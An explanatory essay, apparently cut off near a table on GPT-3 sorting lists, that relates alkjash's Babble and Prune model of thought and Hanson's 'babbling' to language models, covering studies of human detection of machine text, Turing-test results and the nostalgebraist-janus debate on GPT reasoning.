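# Babble and Prune as an analogy for language models

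## What alkjash's model says about human thought

Babble and Prune is an informal model of human thought, proposed in January 2018 by a writer under the pen name alkjash in posts on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to reasoning and artificial intelligence. In the model, people arrive at words and ideas in two steps. Babble produces many candidates with little effort or care, and Prune tests them strictly and keeps the best one, or one that is good enough. alkjash offers the model as a guide to writing, conversation and creativity. OpenAI later released the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and other LessWrong writers used alkjash's terms to describe what such models can do and what they lack.

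The pen name alkjash belongs to a mathematician. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post, alkjash writes as an academic worried that colleagues are leaving for AI companies without having heard the basic arguments that AI could be an existential risk. In the 2018 posts, the mathematical background shows mainly in the metaphors. The first post, "Babble", draws its metaphors from randomized algorithms, and the sequel, *More Babble*, from graph theory. They appeared on January 10 and 12, according to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Babble and Prune*, and others followed, including "Prune" and "Write". The tone is playful, and alkjash's introduction to the series, *Babble and Prune*, presents the two steps as rival gods fighting over the reader's mind. Neither of the first two posts reports an experiment, and their main evidence is what alkjash notices when putting a sentence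 together.

### Choosing a word

In alkjash's model, a speaker halfway through a sentence finds the next word by generating and filtering candidates rather than by reasoning toward it. Babble produces possibilities at random, subject to a weak, local filter that checks whether a word is the right part of speech, has roughly the right meaning, and fits the context. Prune then applies a strong, global filter that checks whether the speaker believes the sentence with that word in it, whether the word has the right connotations, and whether the whole thought reads smoothly.

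To fill the gap in "The flood ___ the bridge", Babble might generate "damaged", "drowned", "washed", "ruined" and "crossed". All are verbs, and most have something to do with water or harm. "Drowned" has the wrong connotations. "Ruined" reads well, but a speaker who knows that the bridge reopened the next morning does not believe it. The speaker keeps "damaged". The weak filter could not have decided between "ruined" and "damaged", because both fit the neighboring words and the choice depends on what happened to the bridge.

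alkjash extends the account from words to thoughts. People build many rough hypotheses at little cost, follow each one to its consequences and discard the failures, a method that makes sense if, as alkjash believes, people check ideas far more easily than they produce them.

### A walk through associations

The first post compared Babble to a pseudorandom generator, a program whose outputs look like independent random draws. *More Babble* corrects this by explaining that each candidate depends on the ones before it. The next word to come to mind is often a variation on the last one, in sound or meaning. alkjash's better analogy is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. PageRank scores a page by the chance that a surfer ends up there after following links at random and occasionally jumping to a new starting point.

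In Babble's case the network consists of words and concepts, and the links are associations of any kind: rhyme, visual resemblance, meaning, private memory. The Chinese words for snow and blood sound alike (both are "xue"), so the two sit close together in alkjash's own network, and that link once produced an image of a bleeding winter in a high school essay. alkjash describes the walk only in words, but it has a standard formula. Let p_t(v) be the probability that the walk is at node v after t steps, w(u,v) the strength of the link from u to v, and W(u) the total strength of all links leaving u. Let r be the chance of a restart and s(v) the chance that a restart lands on v. Then:

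p_{t+1}(v) = r · s(v) + (1 − r) · Σ_u p_t(u) · w(u,v) / W(u)

The second term keeps the walk near where it already was, with a preference for strong links. The first lets it escape.

alkjash illustrates this with a game of Scrabble. The player holds J, R, K, A, X and N and sees an open M on the board. The candidates come in a run of near neighbors: MAJR, MRAJ, MRAN, MARN, then MARX, which the rules exclude as a proper noun, and then MARK. The player sets MARK aside and starts again elsewhere, at an open A next to a triple-word square. Strings ending in A lead nowhere (NARA, NAXRA, JARA, JAKA, RAKA). With the A inside the word, the player runs through ARAN, AKAN and AKAR and reaches AJAR, which scores (1 + 8 + 1 + 1) × 3 = 33 points. By now the other players are staring, so the search stops there. AJAR may not be the best move on the board, but it is a satisfactory one, and the model allows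 Prune to settle for that.

Nobody could store such a network as a list, since it has to include combinations the thinker has never met. alkjash proposes that a mind needs only a way to compute the neighbors of its current node. In this model, a good network has useful nodes and is well connected, so that a walk doesn't stay in one region and miss relevant ideas in another. Graph theorists call a network an expander if every sizable group of nodes has many links leading out of it, and alkjash guesses that the mathematician Ramanujan had an exceptionally good expander. One reader objected that Ramanujan was also right remarkably often, which suggests that he had an excellent Prune as well.

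### Training each step, and the cost of a strict Prune

alkjash treats the two steps as separate skills, and borrows a trick from software testing to show how a person could train one without the other. Programmers test a component by connecting it to a simple stand-in for the rest of the system. To exercise Babble, replace Prune with a filter that is explicit and a little silly, such as the syllable count of a haiku or the dictionary in Scrabble. All the effort then goes into finding candidates. To exercise Prune, replace Babble with other people's words, through reading and conversation.

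The second exercise has a side effect. Published writing has already passed through somebody else's Prune, so people who read and listen much more than they write or speak get used to judging excellent material, which their own Babble cannot match. Everything they think of saying sounds embarrassing or empty to them, so they say nothing, or they think of a witty reply ten minutes after the conversation has moved on. alkjash's remedy is to loosen Prune for a while and put up with platitudes until Babble catches up. The opposite fault, saying whatever comes to mind, supposedly afflicts people who read and listen too little, but one commenter reported reading a lot, talking little and having almost no filter.

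In the comments, readers suggested that whatever passes Prune becomes training material for Babble, and alkjash quickly adopted the idea. A speaker who has rejected clumsy phrasings for years eventually stops thinking of them, and good phrasings come first. This is a second reason to avoid an overly strict Prune. If it accepts almost nothing, Babble has too little to learn from to improve. The boundary between the steps also moves with practice. An expert's first, unfiltered thought may already contain a structured argument, because the expert has spent years filtering earlier attempts. An observer who sees only fluent output therefore cannot tell how much checking went into it at the time.

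### What readers disputed

The most persistent critic in the comments argued that Babble could not be random, because there are too many possible thoughts for random generation ever to hit on one that Prune would accept. The critic held that pattern matching must steer the process, and pointed out a testable difference. If Babble is a random walk on a network, people can improve it only by improving the network. If a pattern matcher directs the walk, people can train the matcher as well as the network, and reading nonfiction might help one while writing novels helps the other. alkjash largely conceded, explaining that "random" had meant random with a bias from the weak filter, and that pattern matching seemed a better description of the bias. The two views conflict less than the exchange suggests, because the links in a weighted walk can get their strengths from learned patterns while the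 walk still chooses among them by chance.

alkjash added that Babble probably runs on several levels, from single words up to whole arguments held in memory, and admitted to having no sharper picture than that. The critic replied that thoughts and words more likely come from separate processes. If they do, then Scrabble and haiku train a person's phrasing and leave the ideas alone, and brainstorming would be the better exercise.

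Another reader questioned whether there are two steps at all, arguing that any search through a vast space looks random to someone who does not understand how it works. On this view, Babble selects candidates from an infinite supply and Prune selects again from those, and the only real difference is that people are partly conscious of the second selection and never of the first. alkjash agreed that this was essentially the main distinction but thought it useful, since people have little control over what comes to mind and a good deal of control over how strictly they judge it. That is a fair reply for a person looking for advice, but it does not help in deciding where Babble ends and Prune begins inside a machine. The earlier definition, a quick test of local fit followed by a demanding test of the whole, is more useful for that.

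In a later review of "Babble", the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that most human thinking works this way, but he called the algorithm "pretty lame" and argued that people can do better, even though they usually don't. His own posts teach techniques for using the structure of a problem, such as asking which constraints actually limit the solution and which leave room to spare. Someone who knows this can rule out most of the possible solutions before generating any. On this view, Babble and Prune is what people fall back on when they have no better technique.

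In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that blind variation and selective retention underlie every real increase in knowledge. His theory is the clearest precedent for alkjash's model that readers brought up, and it offers a reply to Wentworth. Campbell knew that people take shortcuts, but he held that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection produced them, and that each shortcut still contains some variation and selection. On this view, Wentworth's techniques store the results of past babbling and pruning rather than replace the process. The two positions are compatible in practice, because Campbell's claim is about where knowledge ultimately comes from, and a person can still save a lot of time by using a method that somebody else found by trial and error. But the claim is very broad. If every clever shortcut counts as stored variation and selection, it is hard to say what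 would count against the theory.

### The claim about infants

"Babble" supports its account of adult thought with a claim about how babies learn speech sounds. It asserts that infants can at first produce every phoneme (distinct speech sound) of every human language, and that they gradually drop the ones their parents do not use or respond to. Since evolution tends to reuse what works, alkjash reasons, people probably learn other things the same way.

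Research on infant speech does not support the first half of the story. In *Infant babbling and speech*, Oller, Wieman and colleagues (1976) argued against the traditional view that babbling contains a random assortment of the world's speech sounds. They found that babbling shows many of the same preferences for particular sounds and sequences that children show later in meaningful speech. In *Cross-species parallels in babbling*, Ter Haar, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) estimated that infants have about three to six syllable types that can form parts of words through the first year, and more after that. The stock of usable syllables therefore grows, whereas in alkjash's story it shrinks. Young chaffinches and white-crowned sparrows fit the story better, since they build up a larger stock of song notes than they need and then lose part of it.

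Children may not need to babble extensively before they learn to talk. Ter Haar and colleagues describe infants who cannot vocalize because they breathe through a surgical opening in the windpipe. Doctors often repair the airway around the end of the second year, and many of these children then learn to talk within months if they have no other disability.

Alkjash's claim is much closer to the truth about hearing than about pronunciation. *The perception of speech modulation cues in lexical tones is guided by early language-specific experience* summarizes evidence that infants in their first months can tell apart almost all phonetic contrasts, including those of languages they have never heard. *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, a 2021 review, dates the general decline in this ability to 6–8 months for foreign vowels and 10–12 months for foreign consonants, with a number of exceptions.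 A claim about what infants can distinguish may have turned into a claim about what they can pronounce.

Good evidence supports the second half of the story, that adults' responses shape which sounds survive. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment with 9-month-olds whose mothers answered their babbling either with a vowel or with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard vowels produced more vowels, and infants who heard the words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants did not adopt their mothers' patterns when the experimenters played recordings of the responses that were not timed to the babbling, as one would expect if a response acts as a signal of success.

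Ritwika, Pretzer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication*, describe infant vocal learning as a combination of variation and selection. They analyzed 143 day-long recordings from devices that infants wore, and found that infants vocalized again sooner after an adult had responded. Responses did not clearly change how far the next sound typically was from the previous one in pitch and loudness, and the software that labeled the recordings makes errors, so this is weaker evidence of selection than the experiment with the mothers. Together, the studies support alkjash's idea that babies try sounds and keep those that work, but not the idea that they start with a complete supply of sounds. That weakens the argument from babies to adults. But alkjash's account of adult thought rested on little besides introspection anyway, so it has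 to be judged separately from the evidence about babies.

### Comparisons with machines in 2018

"Babble" mentions computers only in passing. It cites chatbots and the Postmodernism Generator, a program that assembles mock academic essays, as proof that machines had become good at Babble. Two readers independently suggested generative adversarial networks as a closer parallel, and *More Babble* takes up the idea. In these systems, a neural network called the generator turns random noise into, say, an image, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. One reader pointed out that these systems can have the overly strict Prune that alkjash describes. If the discriminator rejects every generated image as a fake, the generator gets no information about which fakes are better.

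Another reader found the comparison forced and proposed two alternatives. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, one network proposes promising moves and a tree search evaluates them by looking ahead. A chatbot from the Montreal institute MILA used several models to write candidate replies and a separate selection policy to choose which one to send. Both are better matches because they generate and select every time they run. A discriminator operates during training, and the finished generator can produce images without it, much like a speaker whose Prune has already shaped their Babble.

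### Language models and a small example

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, combines randomness with patterns learned from the training text, which determine the probabilities.

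The simplest kind is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word only from the preceding n − 1 words, using counts from a body of text. With n = 2 it looks back a single word, and the probability that b follows a is the number of times "a b" occurs divided by the number of times a occurs. Suppose the text consists of ten true sentences: "owls eat mice" four times, "cows eat grass" three times and "sheep eat grass" three times. A sentence then starts with "owls" with probability 4/10. "Eat" always comes next. After "eat", the model gives "grass" a probability of 6/10 and "mice" 4/10, whatever the animal was. Sampling can produce six sentences:

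| Sentence | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| owls eat grass | 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.24 | no |
| cows eat grass | 0.3 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |
| sheep eat grass | 0.3 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.18 | yes |
| owls eat mice | 0.4 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| cows eat mice | 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12 | no |
| sheep eat mice | 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12 | no |

The most probable sentence uses the most likely word at every step, but it is false and doesn't appear in the text. Of all samples, 48% are false. A reader who knows anything about owls rejects the first line at once by judging whether the whole sentence is believable, which is how the Prune filter works.

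More context also fixes the error in this example. With n = 3, the model conditions on "owls eat" and always continues with "mice". It fails again on "owls in old barns eat", because the two preceding words are now "barns eat". GPT-2 and GPT-3 condition on up to 1,024 and 2,048 tokens respectively, so they can respond to a word many sentences back. They also compute their probabilities with a trained neural network instead of looking up counts, so they can respond to sequences that never occurred in training. The owl example shows that a locally plausible continuation can be false, but not how often this happens in a GPT model.

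An n-gram model also doesn't match Babble as alkjash described it. Neither post explains thought in terms of n-grams. When a reader connected the posts to the economist Robin Hanson's "babbling", talk that relies mostly on which words tend to go together, alkjash replied that Babble was a broader term and could include entire arguments recalled from memory. Even the weak filter checks whether a word suits the context and the area of meaning, and a model can't do that if its input no longer includes the owl when it reaches the verb.

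## Two meanings of babble and Sarah Constantin's argument about GPT-2

Robin Hanson's "babbling" is older than alkjash's Babble and means something else. In the blog post *Better Babblers*, Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing which words go together. At order one, a writer knows only which words are common. Order two adds which word best follows a given word, order three which word best follows a given pair, and so on. The writer picks each new word by weighing the recommendations of all these orders. Hanson gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

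score(w) = λ₁ · P(w) + λ₂ · P(w | a) + λ₃ · P(w | b, a) + …

Here a is the last word, b is the word before it, and the weights λ sum to 1. Hanson applies the same idea at larger scales, where the kind of chapter that opens a book suggests what kind should come next.

Simple counting can only estimate the lowest order correlations between words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs, a trillion triples and 10^40 sequences of ten words, so almost no long sequence appears in a database. Statistical models can estimate somewhat higher order correlations, and machine learning can go further with enough data. But Hanson argues that much of what people know consists of very high order correlations, which come from "deep" structures of knowledge and don't reduce to low order ones.

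Hanson's main evidence is eighteen years of grading student essays. He tries to teach a deep structure of concepts, but the median student mostly learns which words to use and which combinations sound good. When the deep answer to an exam question differs from the one that word associations suggest, most students get it wrong. An economics student might say that a cap on rents makes apartments easier to find, because "cap", "affordable" and "help for renters" often appear together, although the supply and demand model from the lectures predicts a shortage. Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling", and he finds it in polite conversation, inspirational TED talks and punditry. His claim about students is an impression from teaching, and he doesn't count how often they fail in this way.

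Hanson's distinction is a matter of degree, because he describes deep knowledge as a source of very high-order correlations between words. A program that predicts text therefore doesn't have to babble. If it predicted well enough where deep structure matters, it would have to contain something that serves the same function as deep knowledge.

### A kind of talk and a step in thinking

Hanson uses "babble" for finished talk with little knowledge behind it. alkjash's Babble is a step in producing talk, before the strict filter of Prune. Something can be one without being the other. A speaker who carefully edits a TED talk full of platitudes prunes hard but still babbles in Hanson's sense. A physicist's first, unfiltered guess at a solution is Babble in alkjash's sense, but it may draw on a deep understanding of the problem.

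The reader who connected alkjash's posts to Hanson had thought the first post described pretty much what Hanson meant by babble, and asked for a typology to keep different things apart. The reader also argued that testing deep hypotheses efficiently lies outside Babble and Prune. alkjash had not known Hanson's usage, and thought Babble, as the broader term, could also generate deep content.

The writer Sarah Constantin applied Hanson's idea to language models in February 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Her post quotes Hanson at length and does not name alkjash. In the comments, a reader proposed something much closer to alkjash's model, in which people generate a babble of things to say and do, then predict which of them would get them yelled at. Another reader had just done this, posting a different comment because their first draft seemed likely to lose votes. The discussion had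 by then moved from Hanson's meaning of "babble" to alkjash's, and the change could go unnoticed because the word was the same.

### Constantin's argument

Constantin begins by describing how she read the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI had picked for quality and published. When she skimmed them, they all looked normal, including a press release about unicorns, a fantasy battle and a homework essay on the American Civil War. When she read one on a subject that interested her, she found it obviously absurd. But her attention drifted during one about video games, and it seemed unobjectionable.

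The samples stop making sense when read carefully. The unicorns have a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. They may have originated when a human met a unicorn, which presupposes that unicorns already existed. In the fantasy sample, Aragorn wins the battle by drawing his sword, and the day turns to dusk as the morning mist clears. Scott Alexander, writing about the same samples in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), found the big picture beautiful and the details a mess. For example, the dwarf Gimli "had been in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it".

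Constantin's remaining premise, which follows Hanson, is that much human talk needs no reasoning. She adds from her own experience that job applicants all seemed bright to her, but most could not solve a simple math problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter in conversation than the rest. She concludes that a machine without human intelligence can produce a style that fools people who are not concentrating on the content. In her words, OpenAI had achieved the ability to "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot".

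That claim is about readers, but Constantin makes a stronger one in the title of her post, that humans who are not concentrating are not general intelligences. This seems to cover speakers and writers too. The GPT-2 samples can't support the stronger claim, because two texts can look alike to a skimming reader even if different kinds of processes wrote them. An inattentive person telling a story rarely makes dusk fall in the morning, so even careless speakers seem to keep track of things that GPT-2 lost. The stronger claim has to rest on the examples of Hanson's students and Constantin's job applicants.

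Her claim about readers also has a weakness. She mentions a few acquaintances who could not find anything wrong with the samples even when asked to look for flaws. If they were trying, as they presumably were, then concentration was not enough, and they lacked some skill or habit that Constantin had.

### What the replies change

One commenter offered an explanation more flattering to people. Readers correct a repeated "the" without noticing, and they may likewise turn a contradictory passage into the nearest story that makes sense. Another reader reported taking the nonsense in the samples for sloppy writing. On this account, skimming uses a good deal of understanding, because the reader supplies the coherence that the text lacks. The practical danger is the same, since readers still fail to notice that a machine wrote the text. But the experience of skimming would then be weak evidence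 of how simple the reader's mind is at the time. Asking skimmers afterwards what they had read could help decide between the two accounts. Those who had repaired the passage would describe an animal with one horn, while those who had barely processed it would remember almost nothing.

Some readers disagreed that conversation hides intelligence. One was confident that, after talking for a few minutes with each of nine people whose IQs were spread evenly from 70 to 130, they could place most of them in the correct half. Another listed the signs they looked for, such as whether a person can build a model of an unfamiliar subject or explain a chain of causes. Neither had data, and a third reader pointed out that people deliberately change how they talk to suit their company. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because small talk rarely calls for the kind of causal explanation the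 second reader looked for.

The objection to the title is harder to answer. A commenter called the title a category error, because concentration is a passing state and general intelligence is an overall capacity. People switch between skimming and thinking without warning, often because something strikes them as odd. Someone who is skimming can still stop and work out how many horns the unicorn has.

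Similar mistakes also don't show that two systems work the same way. Alexander inferred from the dreamlike samples that GPT-2 works like the dreaming brain, though he also suggested that all bad prediction machines might sound like this. In a later LessWrong exchange, a commenter proposed that GPT models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgments, and compared GPT-4's chess to that of a slightly drunk grandmaster playing fast and blindfolded. The proposed test was to train a person and a model on the same unfamiliar sequence and see whether they made the same errors. The other side replied that newer models may do something unlike human thought at a higher level, and that comparing errors won't settle the question without also examining what happens inside the model. This seems right, and it applies to Constantin's title as much as to chess.

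### Can people tell machine text from human text?

Experiments since 2019 support Constantin's claim that machine text fools ordinary readers. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 online workers five passages each from stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and the others by either GPT-2 or GPT-3. Participants identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of GPT-2's absurdities, which Constantin thought obvious on a careful reading, did not reveal to paid judges that a machine had written the text.

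Their reasons help explain why. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups, 47% of the labels the researchers assigned concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Among other participants, who first practiced on three examples with explained answers, the share for content was 50%, but accuracy reached only 55%. Focusing on content helped a little at most, perhaps because GPT-3 made fewer mistakes there.

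Later results are similar for most readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracy in telling AI text from human text of 50–52% for personal self-descriptions, across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% for poems. Readers may struggle partly because machine text is pleasant to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Feedback on their answers weakened this assumption.

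In a conversation, the judge can get more evidence by choosing the questions. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a language model. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a bot. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the harder version, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. They analyzed 1,023 five-minute games with 284 participants, and later 396 fifteen-minute games. A "persona" prompt instructed some models to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

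| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The interrogators mostly kept to the kind of conversation in which Hanson expected babblers to do well. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. But harder questions might not have exposed the machines in the way Constantin had in mind. Verdicts that picked a witness as human for not knowing something were among the most accurate.

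Hanson expected people to set themselves apart from machines by making deeper sense, by developing distinctive personal styles, or by using ironic, insider talk that changes too fast for machines to have enough data. In these games, the persona's use of slang and internet culture helped the machine. Undergraduates, who could ask about campus life, still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 69% of games, compared with 76% among participants recruited online.

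### Whether attention makes the difference

Constantin wanted to know whether brain waves associated with concentration would predict who could spot GPT-2's text. None of the experiments above recorded how hard people were concentrating. The closest substitutes are reading time, eye movements and fatigue, but none of these settles her question.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked whether reading time affects accuracy. In the experiment, 251 judges compared pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one "written by a human", but all the writers had access to the same chatbot, and many had pasted its answers almost word for word. The judges were unknowingly being tested on whether they could pick out writers whom Tabach had warned about AI detection software, and they chose those writers only 54% of the time overall. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that its 1,054 participants did not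 reliably detect machine-written news. It attributes a drop in accuracy after about 30 items to fatigue, but very few participants can have judged that many, since there were only 2,318 judgments, or about two per person.

Eye-tracking research complicates Constantin's account. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers were near chance at telling machine-written news from human-written news, but a program could predict the source from their gaze and bodily responses, so the readers were reacting to a difference they couldn't report. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) mentions a 2024 study of whether lasting traits such as fluid intelligence and executive functioning predict how well people detect machine-written text. Comparing people by their traits can't test Constantin's hypothesis, which is about how the same person does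 better at some moments than at others.

The most informative evidence comes from an experiment in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether nonfiction articles were machine-written and to explain each decision in a paragraph, partly to make sure that they read the texts. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles, but also about 52% of the human-written ones. Five people who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and about 4% of the human-written ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

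In this small group, then, experience with machine prose mattered far more than careful reading. The experienced readers also relied heavily on words the models use often, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structure. Constantin had suggested that perhaps only conscious, logical thought could detect a bot, but these readers did it largely by recognizing patterns, which is close to the opposite. Such patterns can change between models. One of the five readers caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro.

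### Explicit reasoning after GPT-2

In 2019 Constantin thought that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not explicit reasoning. This was a reasonable description of GPT-2, but it is now out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, without human hints but with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at a cost of about $2.30 each. Without web search it got 46. Each condition was run only once, so a repeat might differ by a few problems.

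One of the problems is similar to the exam question that Hanson used to expose babbling. It asks for the Page time, a quantity in black-hole physics, in a four-dimensional setting. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, so a solver who relies on resemblance will find formulas that look right but give the wrong answer. The correct solution requires adapting the equations and solving them numerically, with special care at the endpoints. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations and got the correct answer.

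Careful reading has also started to turn up mistakes in the human solutions. The researchers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found that the model's answers were correct and the human solutions had subtle errors.

Hanson's students failed on questions set by someone else, and so far the physics results cover only questions of that kind. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as applications of known techniques, and none required a new theory. In their experience, agents asked to propose their own problems dwell on details physicists would find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first is too hard. Chandra and colleagues did not measure this, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

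## The claim that GPT-3 babbles and lacks a critic

In November 2021, nostalgebraist and janus debated on LessWrong how well GPT models could reason. The blogger nostalgebraist had run a chatbot on one GPT model after another and read tens of thousands of samples. His post *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) argued that making the models larger mostly removes noise from abilities the small ones already show. He had drafted it in July and published it unfinished, noting that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. janus, who used GPT-3 for long, exploratory pieces of writing, replied in the comments as one of the "enthusiasts" the post criticizes.

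The post predicts that larger models will not be smart in any way that GPT-3 is not. They will more often produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but they will still be weak at such reasoning, and little will result from it. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-3 recites an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, drifts into an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and finishes as a cheerful film review. He thought a larger model would stay coherent for longer but then fail just as badly. janus asked why a model that imitates the surface of reasoning couldn't also learn the real patterns, and nostalgebraist answered by describing how he thinks.

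### The babbler and the critic

Nostalgebraist's own reasoning often looks to him like a game between two parts of his mind. A GPT-like "babbler" produces an inner monologue in his voice, which argues some point as confidently as if he believed it, although he had no particular idea to express. After a while he steps back, and a "critic" checks whether the monologue makes sense, whether the idea is new, whether there are counterexamples, and whether the argument proves too much. The critic rejects most monologues, and the babbler then tries again, influenced by the rejection in a way nostalgebraist can't explain.

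Suppose the babbler argues that hospitals must be dangerous because so many people die in them. The critic objects that by the same reasoning fire engines cause fires, and rejects the whole monologue, not just its last sentence.

The game has an inner loop that generates a candidate and an outer loop that evaluates it. Only some passes of the outer loop end with nostalgebraist selecting a candidate as his next idea. He plays a faster version when he looks for a word, which is very close to alkjash's original example, and a version with mental images when he does mathematics. He doubts that this is the only way to reason abstractly, or that everyone does it.

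### Why GPT could not go back

His argument about GPT runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can let a line of thought run on and then reject all of it.
2. A GPT model chooses each token given the text so far, including its own earlier output, and can't delete any of it.
3. Nobody can recognize a bad argument until a good part of it exists.
4. By then the model has already written that part and has to continue from it, so "there's no going back".
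5. Reasoning therefore needs something that can throw away a whole candidate, and a language model probably belongs inside a larger algorithm that does this.

nostalgebraist compared GPT to the part of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, that supplies quick hunches about a position, without the slower search that checks them.

janus agreed that mistakes were especially damaging for GPT, but blamed the sampling. A model may give a token only a modest probability, but once the sampler has picked it, the token is a fixed part of the text and the model treats its own guess as established fact. janus also allowed for an exception: the prompt could introduce a way of taking mistakes back.

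That exception points to a gap between steps 2 and 4. The model can't delete a sentence, but it can write "that was wrong" and continue from there. So the argument also needs the premise that the model won't write such a retraction when it should. This was reasonable to believe about GPT-3, but it is a claim about what the model had learned, which different training could change.

### Is there a language model in the head?

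Step 5 rests partly on introspection. To nostalgebraist, the babbler felt very much like a model trained to predict text, with the same skill at imitating surface features. He suspected that the brain builds such models easily and would have used one for all its reasoning if that worked. This is weak evidence, as he said, because a method that evolution didn't produce may still work in a machine.

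People are worse than GPT-3 at predicting the next token, though one might expect them to be good at it if they carry something like GPT in their heads. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages from the web, and showed them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, a model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which takes about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words.

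In a second experiment, participants saw two tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the true one. Their estimates implied worse probabilities than the smallest GPT-2 model's, but the method also penalizes people for being bad at expressing probabilities as numbers.

People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text is very different from writing it, because a predictor has to allow for every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only one reasonable one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning.

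These results count against the idea that people have a babbler as skilled as GPT, unless they have one but can't use it in a guessing game. The results fit the rest of nostalgebraist's account better. If people predict text worse than GPT-2 but write it better, something besides prediction must make their writing coherent. That could be a critic, but it could also be knowing what they want to say before they start.

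janus's own introspection only partly matched. janus recognized babble and prune in writing, in planning and in working through a proof, but could talk fluently toward a goal with little or no plan. Much of janus's abstract thinking happened aloud, in conversation with collaborators, and any babbling and pruning there took place below awareness. Sometimes a whole chain of thought seemed to arrive at once.

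alkjash's model has room for this, since an expert's first thought can contain the results of years of earlier filtering. But then nostalgebraist's argument is in some trouble. If past pruning can make a person's first attempt good enough to need little checking, training might do the same for a model. janus thought that a single good rollout from GPT-3 already looked like reasoning, and that a system which reasoned as well as janus within one rollout would be the seed of an artificial general intelligence. janus also expected people to build larger systems around GPT, and declined to explain how for fear of speeding this up. So the two agreed about the larger algorithm, and disagreed about how much of the reasoning the language model inside it could do.

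### Memories of reasoning

nostalgebraist had another reason to doubt that GPT would develop its own critic. He thought that a model first learns the easy regularities of language, such as syntax, and then uses them to store enormous amounts of text in compressed form. When it answers a question, it averages over many stored texts that resemble the prompt. Superficial patterns tend to cancel out and deeper ones add up.

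A program such as gzip can compress an advanced mathematics book without understanding any of the mathematics. Similarly, a model could store thousands of examples of reasoning before it could reason, and it would then seem more capable than it was. He took GPT-3's unreliability as the sign of this. GPT-3 almost never makes mistakes in English syntax, so it has presumably learned syntax properly, whereas a skill that works only with some wordings of the prompt probably comes from the averaged memories.

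janus had a good example of such a skill. GPT-3 had to sort lists of five integers, with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A description of the task in plain English | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| No examples, in the style of Python code and documentation | 76% |

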